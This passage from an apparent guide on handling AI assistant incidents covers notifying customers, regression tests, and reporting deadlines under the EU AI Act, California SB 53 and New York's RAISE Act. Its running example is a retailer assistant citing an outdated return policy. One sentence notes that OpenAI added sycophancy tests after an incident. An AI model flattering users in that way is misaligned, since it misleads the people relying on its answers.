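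The retailer next needs to tell affected customers. Its labelled sample contains only about 30 of the roughly 3,000 extra wrong answers, so it must search all the traces for responses that used the old page. The message should include the dates, the false statement and what the customer can do, such as return the headphones within the 60 days the assistant promised. If the investigation isn't finished, the retailer should say so. Anthropic, for example, had to extend its September 9 notice to another model three days later. In 2026, according to InfoQ, some Claude Code users felt "gaslit" by an initial response that implied nothing was wrong.

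Relabelling older samples can show whether the fault began earlier than the team thought. If answers from the previous week also contain the old policy, the fault began before the Monday rebuild and detection took longer than 72 hours. The retailer should mark the whole affected period on its charts and exclude it from future baselines. Otherwise, the higher failure rate from that period will raise the alarm's baseline.

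Finally, the team adds a test and checks that it fails on a saved copy of the faulty version, since a test that passes there wouldn't have caught the problem. Asking about headphones tests only one policy, so a better test compares every policy page in a new index with the dated policy list, which covers the whole class of errors. After its 2025 incident, Anthropic added checks for unexpected characters and planned to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. After its 2026 incident, it promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, have more staff use the exact public version, and roll out changes that might reduce capability more slowly. OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its launch process.

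### Legal deadlines for reporting

Some incidents must also go to a public authority. The table gives the main deadlines in three laws, as they stand in December 2026.

| Law | Whom it binds | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | High-risk rules apply from December 2027 or August 2028 |
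| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | 72 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

The California and New York deadlines described in *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) apply to companies that develop the most advanced models. They don't bind a retailer that only pays to use one. Both laws cover critical safety incidents, which are very different from telling a customer the wrong return window.

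The EU rules could apply to a retailer, because the AI Act defines "provider" more broadly than usual. Under the amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company is a provider if it has an AI system developed and puts it into service under its own name, even if another company supplies the model. The reporting duty covers only high-risk systems, however. The Act's list of these includes assessing a customer's creditworthiness but not ordinary customer support, so an assistant that decided who may pay in instalments could be covered.

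The incident must also be serious. The Act's definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A false promise about headphones would not normally count, but illegal discrimination by a credit assistant against a group of customers might.

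The Article 73 reporting duty has formally applied since August 2026, the date given in the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*, but it will probably have little practical effect until the high-risk rules start. An amendment that came into force on July 27, 2026 postponed those rules to fixed dates, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. The rules that classify systems such as credit assessment as high-risk now start on December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start on August 2, 2028. Older guidance can therefore mislead companies about when the duty begins in practice.

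The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The final deadline runs from the day the provider learns of the incident, but it can also run from the day a deployer, a company that uses the system, does. The provider may send an incomplete report first. Under the Commission's draft guidance, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* describes it, a deployer takes on the provider's reporting duties if it can't reach the provider within 24 hours.

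The deadlines start when the provider becomes aware of an incident, so they limit response time but not detection time. A separate duty to monitor high-risk systems throughout their lifetime partly fills this gap. Article 73 also bars a provider that has not yet informed the authorities from altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. An operator with a high-risk system should therefore save the faulty version, its settings and its traces before repairing it.
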